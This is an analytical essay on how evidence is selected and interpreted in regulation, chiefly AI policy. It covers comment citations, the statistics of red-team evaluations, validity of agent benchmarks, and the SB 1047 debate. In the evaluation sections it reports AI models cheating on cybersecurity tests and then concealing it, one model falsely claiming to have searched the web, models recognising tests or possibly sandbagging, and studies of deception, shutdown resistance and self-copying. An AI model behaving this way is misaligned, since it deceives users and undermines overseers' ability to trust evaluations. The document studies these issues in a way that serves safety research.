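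It is much harder to show that the volume of material in a rule's file changed the rule than to show that the file is large. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) followed EPA's air toxics rules from before the draft until after the final version. They argue that participation is lopsided at the less visible stages and that this affects what the rules say. They also consider whether EPA might have published an overly strict draft because it expected pressure from industry. If it did, a later concession would look like industry influence in the record even though the agency had planned for it from the start.

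The political scientist Daniel Carpenter similarly warns that a rule matching one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture, a point Tran and colleagues repeat. The group may have been right, or the statute may have left the agency no alternative. To show capture, a researcher would need an independent idea of what the agency would have done without the group's influence, and for a technical rule that is often what is in dispute.

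### What opponents of a rule cite

Tobacco regulation offers some of the best material for studying how people select evidence, because the industry has long contested health rules and others can check the sources it uses. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to regulate e-cigarettes and asked for views on limiting flavours. Hemmerich, Klein and Berman (2017), in *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products*, examined key comments on flavours and found that opponents of regulation relied more often than supporters on sources that were not peer reviewed and that involved conflicts of interest.

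A New Zealand consultation on e-cigarettes produced a similar pattern. In 57 submissions, 37 per cent of the evidence industry cited was peer-reviewed, against 64 per cent for health organisations, according to *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations*. Industry also cited work connected to tobacco companies more often (15.5 per cent against 4.3 per cent). When the UK consulted on plain cigarette packaging in 2012, four tobacco companies cited 74 pieces of evidence against it. In *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’*, Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore (2014) judged this evidence to be of poor quality and found no independent, peer-reviewed item that supported the companies' case.

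Evans-Reeves and her co-authors belonged to a tobacco control research group, so they had views about packaging, but anyone can check a list of citations. Journals also publish much more on the health effects of smoking than on smuggling or shop revenues, which complicates the comparison because a party arguing about business costs will find fewer peer-reviewed papers to cite. Peer review also does not guarantee independence, since 11 of the 18 industry-connected sources that industry cited in New Zealand were peer-reviewed.

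Advocates can also take a sound figure and drop the assumptions behind it, as happened in Europe with the AI Act. When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it published a supporting study of the costs, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. The study estimated that compliance might add about 17 per cent to the cost of a high-risk AI system. That July the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that had already criticised the proposal, used the study to argue that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20 per cent.

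CEPS researchers published a rebuttal in September. They objected that the 17 per cent applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5 to 15 per cent of all AI applications, and only to companies that did not yet meet any of the requirements. If a tenth of AI spending went on high-risk systems and no company already met any of the requirements, the 17 per cent would come to 1.7 per cent of all AI spending.

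The Center had taken its position before it used the study, and its omission was one-sided, so this use counts as ammunition by two of the four tests. The original researchers could correct it because they had published their assumptions and were willing to reply. One of them, Andrea Renda, had earlier scored the Commission's first 70 impact assessments. Hahn and Tetlock report that only 19 per cent of those gave a best estimate of total costs. Leaving out a cost figure would have prevented this misuse, but it would also have made the assessment less useful to an undecided official. EU legislators adopted the Act in 2024 with its high-risk category in place, and nobody has shown that either the €31 billion figure or the rebuttal changed the text.

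### Evidence in comments on AI

Tran and colleagues built their sample of comments on AI by searching the Federal Register for terms such as "large language model" and "frontier model", and got 208 results. From these they kept 40 dockets, the public files that agencies open for a proposal or a request for information. Each was closely related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report.

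Tran and colleagues kept 2,664 of the 13,698 comments in the dockets. They removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, about 80 per cent of which came from individuals. They also removed near-identical comments from mass campaigns, files with no readable text and any attachments after the first.

To find the citations, the researchers converted each comment to plain text and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, list every source, with separate instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists. They checked its output against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. About 80 per cent of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found 81 to 90 per cent of those the human readers had found. Fixed rules then sorted most sources by type, for instance by recognising government web addresses. Another model, Claude Opus 5, looked up the sources that the rules could not place. The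 researchers kept only its high-confidence answers, and 620 of the 623 they checked were right.

The final list has 26,540 sources. Just over half are websites, a fifth are research articles, almost as many are government documents, and 6 per cent are legal citations. A statistical model then compared groups of commenters while holding comment length constant.

| Commenter | Sources cited, relative to a business comment of the same length | Share of cited research that was the commenter's own | Share of that own research that was preprints |
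|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.0 | 15.6% | 64.1% |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | 1.6% | 28.6% (2 of 7) |
| Government body | 2.2 | 15.6% | 18.5% (5 of 27) |
| Civil society group | 2.3 | 13.7% | 48.6% |
| University | 2.4 | 40.3% | 38.5% |
| Individual | 0.6 | not reported | not reported |

The differences among the four groups that cited most could be due to chance, but the gap between each of them and business is unlikely to be. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did, and government bodies cited more than three times as many government documents. Extraction errors probably did not cause these gaps. The method for sorting organisations into types was right in 84 of 100 test cases, and random sorting mistakes usually make groups look more alike than they are.

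Preprints made up about 42 per cent of the research cited. They were common in every group, and no group used them more than another once the model allowed for differences between organisations. In the tobacco studies, by contrast, the regulated industry relied much less on peer-reviewed work than its opponents did. AI researchers of all kinds publish preprints first, so citing one is not the warning sign it might be in medicine. Of the distinct preprints in the comments, 43.5 per cent later passed peer review, and others may still pass.

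Tran and colleagues report finding little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. Their data do rule out a simple version of it, in which companies swamp agencies with research papers. But Wagner's concern was volume, and the study's comparison holds length constant. Longer comments contained many more citations in every group, so a company that wrote 80 pages could still supply far more material than a university that wrote eight. The study also set aside extra attachments, which might have added to the volume, although only 165 submissions had any.

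The business row also leaves out trade associations, which speak for companies. They cited legal sources at about 3.3 times the business rate and government documents at 2.3 times. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies write informally and their associations make the case in terms that agencies use. If so, a company can leave the formal record to its association and focus on lobbying and testimony, which are not in the sample.

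Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research, but their table shows that universities do so far more. Universities' own research made up 40.3 per cent of the research they cited, against 15.6 per cent for businesses. The figures support a narrower claim, that when businesses cite their own research, most of it has not been peer reviewed. Even that claim rests on 117 citations, and elsewhere in the paper Tran and colleagues present it as a pattern for further study.

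The evidence is stronger that self-citation is concentrated in a few organisations. Just over half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited themselves, but 38 of them made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, or about 55 per cent. These 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. An agency worried about a narrow evidence base would therefore do better to identify the heavy self-citers than to discount businesses as a category. But the count may miss some companies' self-citations, because businesses cite mostly websites, for which the affiliation data are less complete than for research articles. This gap could affect AI developers, which tend to publish their safety test results on their own sites.

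Self-citation can be reasonable, because a university laboratory that has tested an AI system, or the company that built it, may know more about it than anyone else. An official needs to know whether the commenter also mentioned conflicting work, but the study did not record how commenters used citations.

Tran and colleagues' labels for the commenters go further than their data support. They describe civil society groups as honest brokers, in Pielke's sense of people who widen the range of choice, because these groups cite many kinds of source. They find "clear evidence" that businesses are issue advocates, because businesses cite few kinds. But a group could cite 50 sources of four kinds in support of a single ban, and a company could set out three workable options without citing anything. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record which options a comment endorsed. They also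 suggest that industry's calls for evidence-based policy may be a delaying tactic, since companies supply so little evidence in comments, but a low citation count is weak evidence of motive.

The study also cannot show whether the citations had any effect. Many of the dockets were requests for information that have not led to a regulation, so there is no final text to compare with the comments. The sample leaves out dockets that drew no government response, so it contains the cases that most interested agencies. The paper describes 40 dockets, but one of its main statistical models covers 26, so some dockets may have contributed few comments or none.

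### Research that only one party cites

Selective use of research is easier to see when two sides write about the same subject. *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2024), a working paper published in revised form in *Science* in 2025, matched research papers to the congressional and think tank documents that cited them between 1995 and 2021. According to The Journalist's Resource's article on the published version, *Study reveals stark divide in how Democrats and Republicans cite science*, documents from Democratic-controlled committees were 1.8 times as likely to cite research as those from Republican-controlled committees, and left-leaning think tanks were five times as likely to cite it as right-leaning ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited on average 196 more papers in the next two-year term. Only 5 to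 6 per cent of papers were cited by both sides.

The left-of-centre Urban Institute and the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute each published a document on the minimum wage. Of the 62 papers they cited between them, only one appeared in both documents. The Urban Institute drew on several papers about how minimum wages affect the distribution of income, while the Employment Policies Institute cited almost only papers about job losses and labour supply. Either document could have given a reader accurate findings on only part of the question.

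The 5 per cent figure exaggerates the division, however, because most papers get few citations, and a paper that only one document cites cannot have citations from both sides. Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, looked only at papers with at least two citations. They calculated that both sides would cite 14.1 per cent of these papers if party made no difference, and found that both sides cited 6.7 per cent. Party therefore roughly halves the overlap, which is a substantial effect but a much smaller one than the 5 per cent figure suggests.

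The difference between the papers that Democrats and Republicans cite has more than one possible explanation. Each side may pick the papers that help it, as the ammunition account predicts. But committees also choose different topics when party control changes, and a committee that holds hearings on opioids will cite different work from one that holds hearings on guns. Furnas and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing documents with very similar content, and the differences remained. They also surveyed people who work in politics and found that 96 per cent of Democrats at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased knowledge, compared with 64 per cent of Republicans. Some people may therefore leave out a paper because they distrust its source, rather than because it weakens their case.

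The result most relevant to AI is that the overlap between the two parties' citations varied by field. In economics, energy and pharmacology it was about half what chance would produce, but in computer science it was only a fifth to a quarter. Papers that both parties cited were older, more prominent among scientists and less likely to be preprints, and Furnas and Wang take this as a sign that the parties converge once evidence has accumulated. Research on AI safety is recent, and many of the papers in Tran and colleagues' comments were preprints, so the parties will probably cite few of the same AI safety papers for some time. But the congressional documents that Furnas and Wang studied run only to the Congress that ended in January 2021, before governments had begun testing frontier models, and most of the computer science in them had nothing to do with AI safety.

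## What a safety evaluation can and cannot establish

Parties can also disagree about a result that all of them cite in full. A safety evaluation produces a score, but a rule has to be based on a claim about harm in the world. Getting from the score to that claim takes several steps, and honest readers can differ at each one. They have to judge whether the testers ran enough trials, how hard the testers tried to draw out the capability, whether the test measures what its name suggests, and whether the result holds outside the test. They then have to estimate how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, and how likely and how bad the harm would be.

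### No failures in 520 trials

Suppose a tester sends a model 520 harmful requests, the number in the widely used AdvBench set, and the model refuses them all. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 520 refusals is (1 − p)⁵²⁰. That chance is 5 per cent when p is 0.574 per cent and lower when p is higher, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is no more than about 0.6 per cent. Dividing three by the number of trials gives almost the same answer.

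If people made a million such requests, a rate of 0.57 per cent would mean about 5,700 failures. A supporter of regulation can truthfully say that the test has not ruled out 5,700 failures, and the company that the testers saw none and the real number may be zero. The tester would need about three million refusals in a row to bring the upper limit down to one failure per million.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a clean result should change a reader's mind and compared it with a single failure. (Red-teaming means attacking a model to make it misbehave.) Suppose an official starts with even odds between two possibilities: the model fails at a certain rate, or it is a better model that fails half as often. For each result, the official compares how likely the two models were to produce it. After 520 trials, the odds become:

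| Worse model's failure rate | After no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for the better model | 1.9 to 1 for the worse model |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the better model | 1.5 to 1 for the worse model |
| 0.2% | 1.7 to 1 for the better model | 1.2 to 1 for the worse model |
| 1% | 14 to 1 for the better model | 6.8 to 1 for the better model |

An official has results from 520 trials of a model that could be either of two, one twice as likely to fail as the other. If failures are rare, both models would probably pass every trial, so the official learns little from a clean result. A single failure nearly doubles the odds that the tested model is the worse one. If failures are common enough that the worse model should fail about five times in 520 trials, a single failure is instead evidence that the tested model is the better one.

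Kaur's formula gives the rate at which a clean result and a single failure carry equal weight. For models that differ by a factor of two, it is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the number of trials, or 0.133 per cent for 520 trials. The formula is approximate but accurate here. At that rate, a clean result shifts the odds by a factor of 1.41 towards the better model, and one failure shifts them by the same factor towards the worse. At about 0.27 per cent, one failure does not shift the odds, and above that it favours the better model. Kaur describes a clean result as 1.4 times as strong as a single failure at a rate of 1 per cent. That is correct about the strength of the evidence, but at that rate both results favour the better model.

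These odds describe how often a model fails. One failure that others can reproduce is enough to show that a model can produce a harmful output, and no number of refusals can show that it can't. An official can therefore reasonably accept one failure in 520 if the concern is insulting replies, but may find one failure decisive if the concern is working instructions for a pathogen.

The calculations also assume independent trials. Many test prompts are variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others. If the 520 requests came in families of ten with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would provide about as much information as 274 independent requests, and the upper limit would rise to roughly 1.1 per cent. The measured rate also depends on whether testers count prompts or responses. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 gave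 four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but Anthropic did not publish how many of those were harmful, so nobody outside the company could work out how often users would receive a harmful response.

Comparing the failure rates of two models takes more trials than setting a limit on the failure rate of one. Kaur estimates that a tester with 520 trials of each model has only a 23 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails 1 per cent of the time and one that fails half as often. An 80 per cent chance would take about 3,700 trials of each. Researchers often skip this kind of calculation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A clean result is weaker still if the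 company reports only the best of several tests.

### How hard the testers tried

A weak test can miss a capability that a model has. Suppose a team of experts attacking a model for a week would succeed against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 refusals to provide as much evidence about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 trials.

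However, a high success rate alone does not make an attack informative. If the team would also have succeeded against 85 per cent of acceptable models, its failure would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A reader therefore needs the team's success rate against models that have the capability as well as its rate against acceptable ones. To estimate the first, the team has to attack a model known to have the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. Without that figure, an outsider cannot tell whether "our experts found nothing" is strong evidence or none. Kaur also warns against counting an expert's hundred attempts as a hundred independent trials, because each attempt builds on the last.

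### Whether the test measures what it names

The strongest models score about 52 per cent on a virology test on which human experts score about 22 per cent, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Two readers may accept these scores and still disagree about whether the models could help a novice make a biological weapon. One may object that answering questions is a different skill from guiding an untrained person through laboratory work, which the test does not involve.

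A score can also overstate a model's skill if the model cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models in 475 cybersecurity runs each, and all five cheated in some runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). They looked up answers online, worked around network restrictions or probed the evaluation software. When the testers asked, the models admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time.

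Tests of AI agents have more places for errors to enter, because someone must write the tasks, simulate the people the agent deals with, and grade the outcome. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that errors at these stages multiply. If a test keeps 70 per cent of the valid signal at the first stage, 80 per cent at the second and 75 per cent at the third, it keeps only 42 per cent overall. Caban documents flaws at each stage:

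- An earlier study found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks. Agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of one set of airline-booking tasks.
- In one customer-service benchmark, an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.
- Of 55 papers on agent evaluation, 26 gave no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. Two graders who each pass 90 per cent of runs at random will agree 82 per cent of the time, so raw agreement can look impressive when it means nothing.

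The evidence is stronger for the individual flaws than for the multiplication formula. Caban calls the formula a heuristic and could not complete it for any of the five benchmark set-ups examined, because none had a usable figure for the grading stage. An automatic rule that checks whether a file exists is consistent without a second grader, but it can make the same error every time.

Caban's broader claim is that about 80 per cent of the papers used a mismatched, incomplete or missing measure of agreement. This is also less certain than the count of 26. Caban and three language models classified the papers separately, and their estimates ranged from 61 to 84 per cent. Their agreement on this question was 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Caban recommends at least 0.67 even for exploratory work.

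### Whether the result holds outside the test

Every request in the 520-trial example was harmful, just as every run in the invented office test contained a conflict. If only one real request in 1,000 resembles the test requests and the model never fails on the rest, the upper limit of 0.57 per cent allows about six failures in a million uses rather than 5,700. If real attackers are more skilful than the people who wrote the test, the limit no longer applies. A test with no failures gives an upper limit on failures in use only if the reader also makes an assumption about how the test requests compare with real ones.

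Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The real queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble requests from determined attackers, who matter most for catastrophic harm.

OpenAI measured how its own models' behaviour in tests differed from their behaviour in real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then in real use after release.

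When a kind of misbehaviour had become at least 1.5 times more or less common, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of change correctly 92 per cent of the time. OpenAI's standard test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. These figures cover only the categories of banned content that both methods could predict. Across all categories, the replays were right 84 per cent of the time.

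The replays predicted actual rates less well. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour in which the model used its browser as a calculator and told the user it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later counted 35.2, about 21 times as many. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The researchers also aimed to detect new misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 30 of every million replies, so their results provide little evidence about rarer and graver harms. They still regard deliberately difficult tests as crucial for those harms.

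### How good the evidence on loss of control is

The EU's code of practice lists loss of control, in which developers can no longer steer a system, among the risks that developers must assess. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded the evidence in 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape control, such as deceiving people, resisting shutdown and copying itself to other computers.

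Three authors independently judged whether each study measured the property it named, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. They rated each point "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" and settled differences by majority vote. One "insufficient" rating made a study's evidence "speculative". If most ratings were "proceed with caution", the evidence was "weakly plausible", or "weakly implausible" if the study had found against the property. If most were "reasonable", it was "highly plausible" or "highly implausible".

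The evidence was weakly plausible for six of the eight properties. It was speculative for self-copying, because the two studies disagreed, and weakly implausible for situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and of whether it is being tested. Uuk and colleagues found the strongest support in tests of deceptive behaviour, where researchers give a model a reason to deceive and watch what it does. Tests that ask a model about itself were harder to interpret, since the model may have memorised the answers.

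All 19 studies were weak on external validity. Some covered more than one property, so there were 25 ratings, and none was "reasonable." Uuk and colleagues think that researchers may never be able to do much better for the most dangerous properties, because no responsible laboratory would let a system escape. An opponent of a rule who asks for realistic proof of loss of control may therefore be asking for evidence that nobody can safely produce.

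"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability. A supporter of regulation could quote only "plausible", and an opponent only "weakly". The grades also depend on the raters' judgement. Stricter raters would have graded six of the eight properties speculative, while more generous ones would have graded deception and the ability to act independently highly plausible. Uuk and Koivula work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The team chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results. The studies cover models only up to mid-2025.

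### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. When OpenAI's researchers asked a model whether it was in a test, it identified standard safety tests as tests 98.9 to 100 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. The rate was far lower with replayed real conversations, and close to the rate in actual use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reported that a recent model usually considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test. The verdict that situational awareness was weakly implausible already looks out of date.

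Good results on a safety test are ambiguous if the model may have recognised that it was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether newer models had behaved better in one test because of improved training or because they recognised the test. A model may also score low on a dangerous skill because it held back, a possibility that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* raises for a dip in one model's results on biological tasks.

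Knowing that it is being tested does not always make a model look safer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes models that often reasoned about the testing. They heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. OpenAI still found the tests useful for comparing models. If a model recognised a test, readers should therefore be less certain about its behaviour outside the test, but they cannot assume that it misbehaves more often than the test found.

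### What the model adds to existing tools

Even a realistic test of a dangerous skill may not show that a model increases danger, because people may be able to do the same thing with a search engine or an older model. Many developers' safety policies depend on the risk a model adds, called its marginal risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one policy whose threshold is "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)" for someone trying to make a weapon. Testers estimate uplift by giving the model to one of two groups and comparing how well they do. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) explains that "material" generally means a study of non-experts found an effect that was both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

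Under that definition, the verdict depends partly on the size of the study. Suppose two of 50 people succeed without the model and five of 50 succeed with it. The success rate rises from 4 to 10 per cent, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 4-point fall to a 16-point rise. The result is not statistically significant, so the developer can say that the study found no material uplift, although the best estimate is that the model more than doubled the success rate. With 500 people in each group and the same percentages, the difference would be significant.

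The choice of comparison matters as much. Suppose 2 per cent of novices succeed with a search engine, and each of five successive models raises that rate by one percentage point. The fifth model's success rate is one point higher than the fourth's and five points higher than the search engine's. A developer can defend using the first comparison, and a critic can defend using the second. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that the field has no shared baseline and that a baseline that moves with each new model can hide the cumulative increase.

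According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools. One reason is the resources required. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) ranks uplift studies and red-teaming as the most comprehensive sources of evidence but notes that they are resource-intensive. Reports of real incidents are still too scarce for reliable statistics.

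### How likely and how bad

Testing a model cannot show how many people will attempt an attack with it, and whether a rule is worthwhile can depend on that number. Suppose testers agree that a model adds one percentage point to the chance that an attack succeeds, and that a successful attack costs $10 million. If 1,000 people a year attempt one, the model causes an expected ten more successful attacks, at a cost of $100 million. If only 50 people try, the expected cost is $5 million. A rule that prevented these additional attacks for $20 million a year would be worth its cost in the first case but not in the second.

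Engineers in the nuclear industry handle such problems by breaking an accident into steps and estimating the probability of each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works when engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail, which they cannot do for a general-purpose AI system. The EU's code asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define it. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues still listed what data to use, how to combine expert judgements and how to check a finished model as open questions.

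Estimates also depend heavily on who makes them. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), researchers asked human experts and language models simulating experts to estimate how much AI would increase the risk from one kind of ransomware attack. The human experts' estimates were much higher, in some cases by more than ten times. The researchers present the numbers as illustrations rather than forecasts.

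### Fair objections and delay

Someone who dislikes an evaluation's result can find a weakness at every step, whether the evaluation found failures or none. A fair objection identifies something that would change the estimate and that somebody could find out before the decision. An objection serves only to delay the decision if no feasible evidence could satisfy it, or if the objector raises it only against unwelcome results.

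| Step | Fair objection | Mere delay |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 520 clean trials cannot support a claim about a one-in-a-million harm | Demanding millions of trials before any decision, or more trials after others have reproduced a catastrophic failure |
| Effort by testers | The testers never tried their method on a model known to have the capability | Saying that cleverer testers might have got a different result, without proposing a method |
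| Meaning of the score | The agent found the answers online, or nobody checked the automatic grader against people | Dismissing all benchmarks as flawed while quoting a favourable one |
| Realism | The requests do not resemble those of the users or attackers whom the rule concerns | Waiting for a real catastrophe or a real escape as proof |
| Test awareness | The model's written reasoning mentions the test | Treating all good behaviour as an act, or all bad behaviour as role-play |
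| Added risk | The study compared the model with no tools at all, although similar models are free | Changing the comparison after seeing the result |
| Likelihood and severity | The estimate rests on an unexplained guess about the number of attackers | Refusing to act until all experts agree on one figure |

Trials with human participants can take months while models advance from week to week, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026). Asking for a new trial of every version may be fair, but a company could use that demand to postpone a rule indefinitely, and a campaigner could use it to block releases. The paper proposes predicting uplift from benchmark scores and saving human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold. The predictions would be useful only if the relationship between scores and uplift held for new models.

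A developer could answer other objections with almost no effort, because it already knows how many trials it ran, how many failed and how many responses it sampled for each prompt. But in a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate published with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

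## The argument over how much evidence an AI rule needs

Legislators often have to decide what to do while experts still disagree about what the tests show. In 2024 California nearly enacted a law on catastrophic risks from AI. Opponents said the bill had no sound basis in evidence, and supporters replied that the evidence already existed. The two sides meant different things by "evidence", and later laws tried to avoid the disagreement by requiring companies to produce more evidence.

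### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test such a model for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and take reasonable steps against that ability if they found it. They would also have had to be able to shut down any model still under their control.

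On 7 August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, asked Wiener to put the bill aside for further study. In her letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she argued that no standardised evaluation could yet tell a developer with confidence whether a model was able to cause such harm. She also wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. To support the claim of little evidence, she cited a paper by Sayash Kapoor and others, which had concluded that there was too little research to measure the marginal risk of openly released models. Her sentence could mean either that little research had been done or that research had found little risk.

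Lofgren accepted weaker evidence of the harm the bill might do than of the catastrophes it was meant to prevent. She saw a "real risk" that companies would leave California or hold back models, and cited Meta's decision not to release one kind of AI system in Europe. She dismissed forecasts of catastrophe as hypothetical, but supported her own forecast with a single example. Such a double standard can indicate strategic use of evidence, although a member of Congress may sincerely care more about jobs in her state than about a remote danger.

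Wiener's reply also relied on forecasts. He quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected models to be able to create new pathogens soon, and he noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named biological weapons as a potential threat. He added that people had also predicted an exodus of companies when California passed its data privacy law, and that it never came.

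Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House then wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom. They described the methods for understanding and reducing AI risks as "still in their infancy", according to Roll Call (2024). A coalition of business groups and think tanks cited their letter when it asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*). Trade associations cite government documents in a similar way in their comments to federal agencies.

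Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September but did not adopt Lofgren's argument. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He mainly objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it would have covered harmless uses of a large model and missed a small but dangerous one. This might have given the public a false sense of security. He also refused to accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, apparently meaning a study of where their abilities were heading. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that he asked the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others to help produce one. In a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener called it absurd to suggest that the bill had no empirical basis. Newsom cited no test results for or against the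 bill in his message.

In December 2024 Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, proposed a stricter test in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024). He argued that governments should go beyond existing law only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. He defined marginal risk more narrowly than most researchers do, as "a new class of risk" that requires a fundamental change in policy. A model that made ordinary fraud ten times more common would add a great deal of marginal risk in the usual sense but perhaps none in his, because fraud is an old class of risk.

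Casado also listed false alarms. People had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and others had predicted that faked videos would distort the 2024 US presidential election. He concluded that AI "appears to be tremendously safe", citing self-driving cars and medical diagnosis, which have no bearing on weapons or cyberattacks. Fortune (2024) reported him saying that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias and should not drive the conversation, though he had done so over SB 1047.

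### The case for a high standard of proof

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers published a more careful argument, which Casado later invoked. In Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AI policy should rest on a scientific understanding of the risks and of what reduces them.
2. That understanding is very limited, and experts disagree about which risks matter and when they will arrive.
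3. A major law passed without it may do more harm than good.
4. So if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard".

Few people on either side would dispute the first two points. The third is an empirical claim about laws, but the proposal gives no example of a law that backfired this way. Failing to pass a law may also do more harm than good, so the conclusion follows only if acting too early is usually the worse mistake. The proposal also leaves its key terms undefined. Opponents of SB 1047 could call it highly committal because it created new legal liability, while Wiener could answer that it mostly required tests the largest companies had already promised to run.

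*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) defines rigorous evidence as information from methods that are transparent, replicable and methodologically sound, which may include theory and simulation as well as tests. A developer's private test would not meet this definition, however carefully the developer ran it. A legislature that accepted only such rigorous evidence might therefore have to ignore most of what anyone knows about the newest models.

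In the meantime, Bommasani and colleagues favoured research on marginal risk, more transparency from developers, perhaps a registry of capable models, and reports of harm after release. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible future conditions, such as a model reaching a given ability, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether a danger will arrive could then still agree on what to do if it does.

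The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, who had signed that proposal, and Kapoor were more sceptical in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the pair's view that estimating the probability of catastrophe from highly general AI is "not meaningful", because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate, whereas insurers can price fire cover using records of past fires. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should not act on speculative estimates or on the precautionary principle, which holds that a sufficiently grave possible harm justifies action before proof.

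Their premise is a good reason to distrust anyone who presents a 10 per cent chance of disaster as a measurement, but it does not show that the chance is small. It also weakens the case against a rule, since nobody can say that a rule's costs outweigh its benefits without at least a rough idea of how likely the harm is.

### Skewed evidence and the history of delay

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, who are technical AI researchers, accept that evidence is essential. But they argue that the existing evidence is biased, so a legislature that waits for more of it will systematically neglect some risks.

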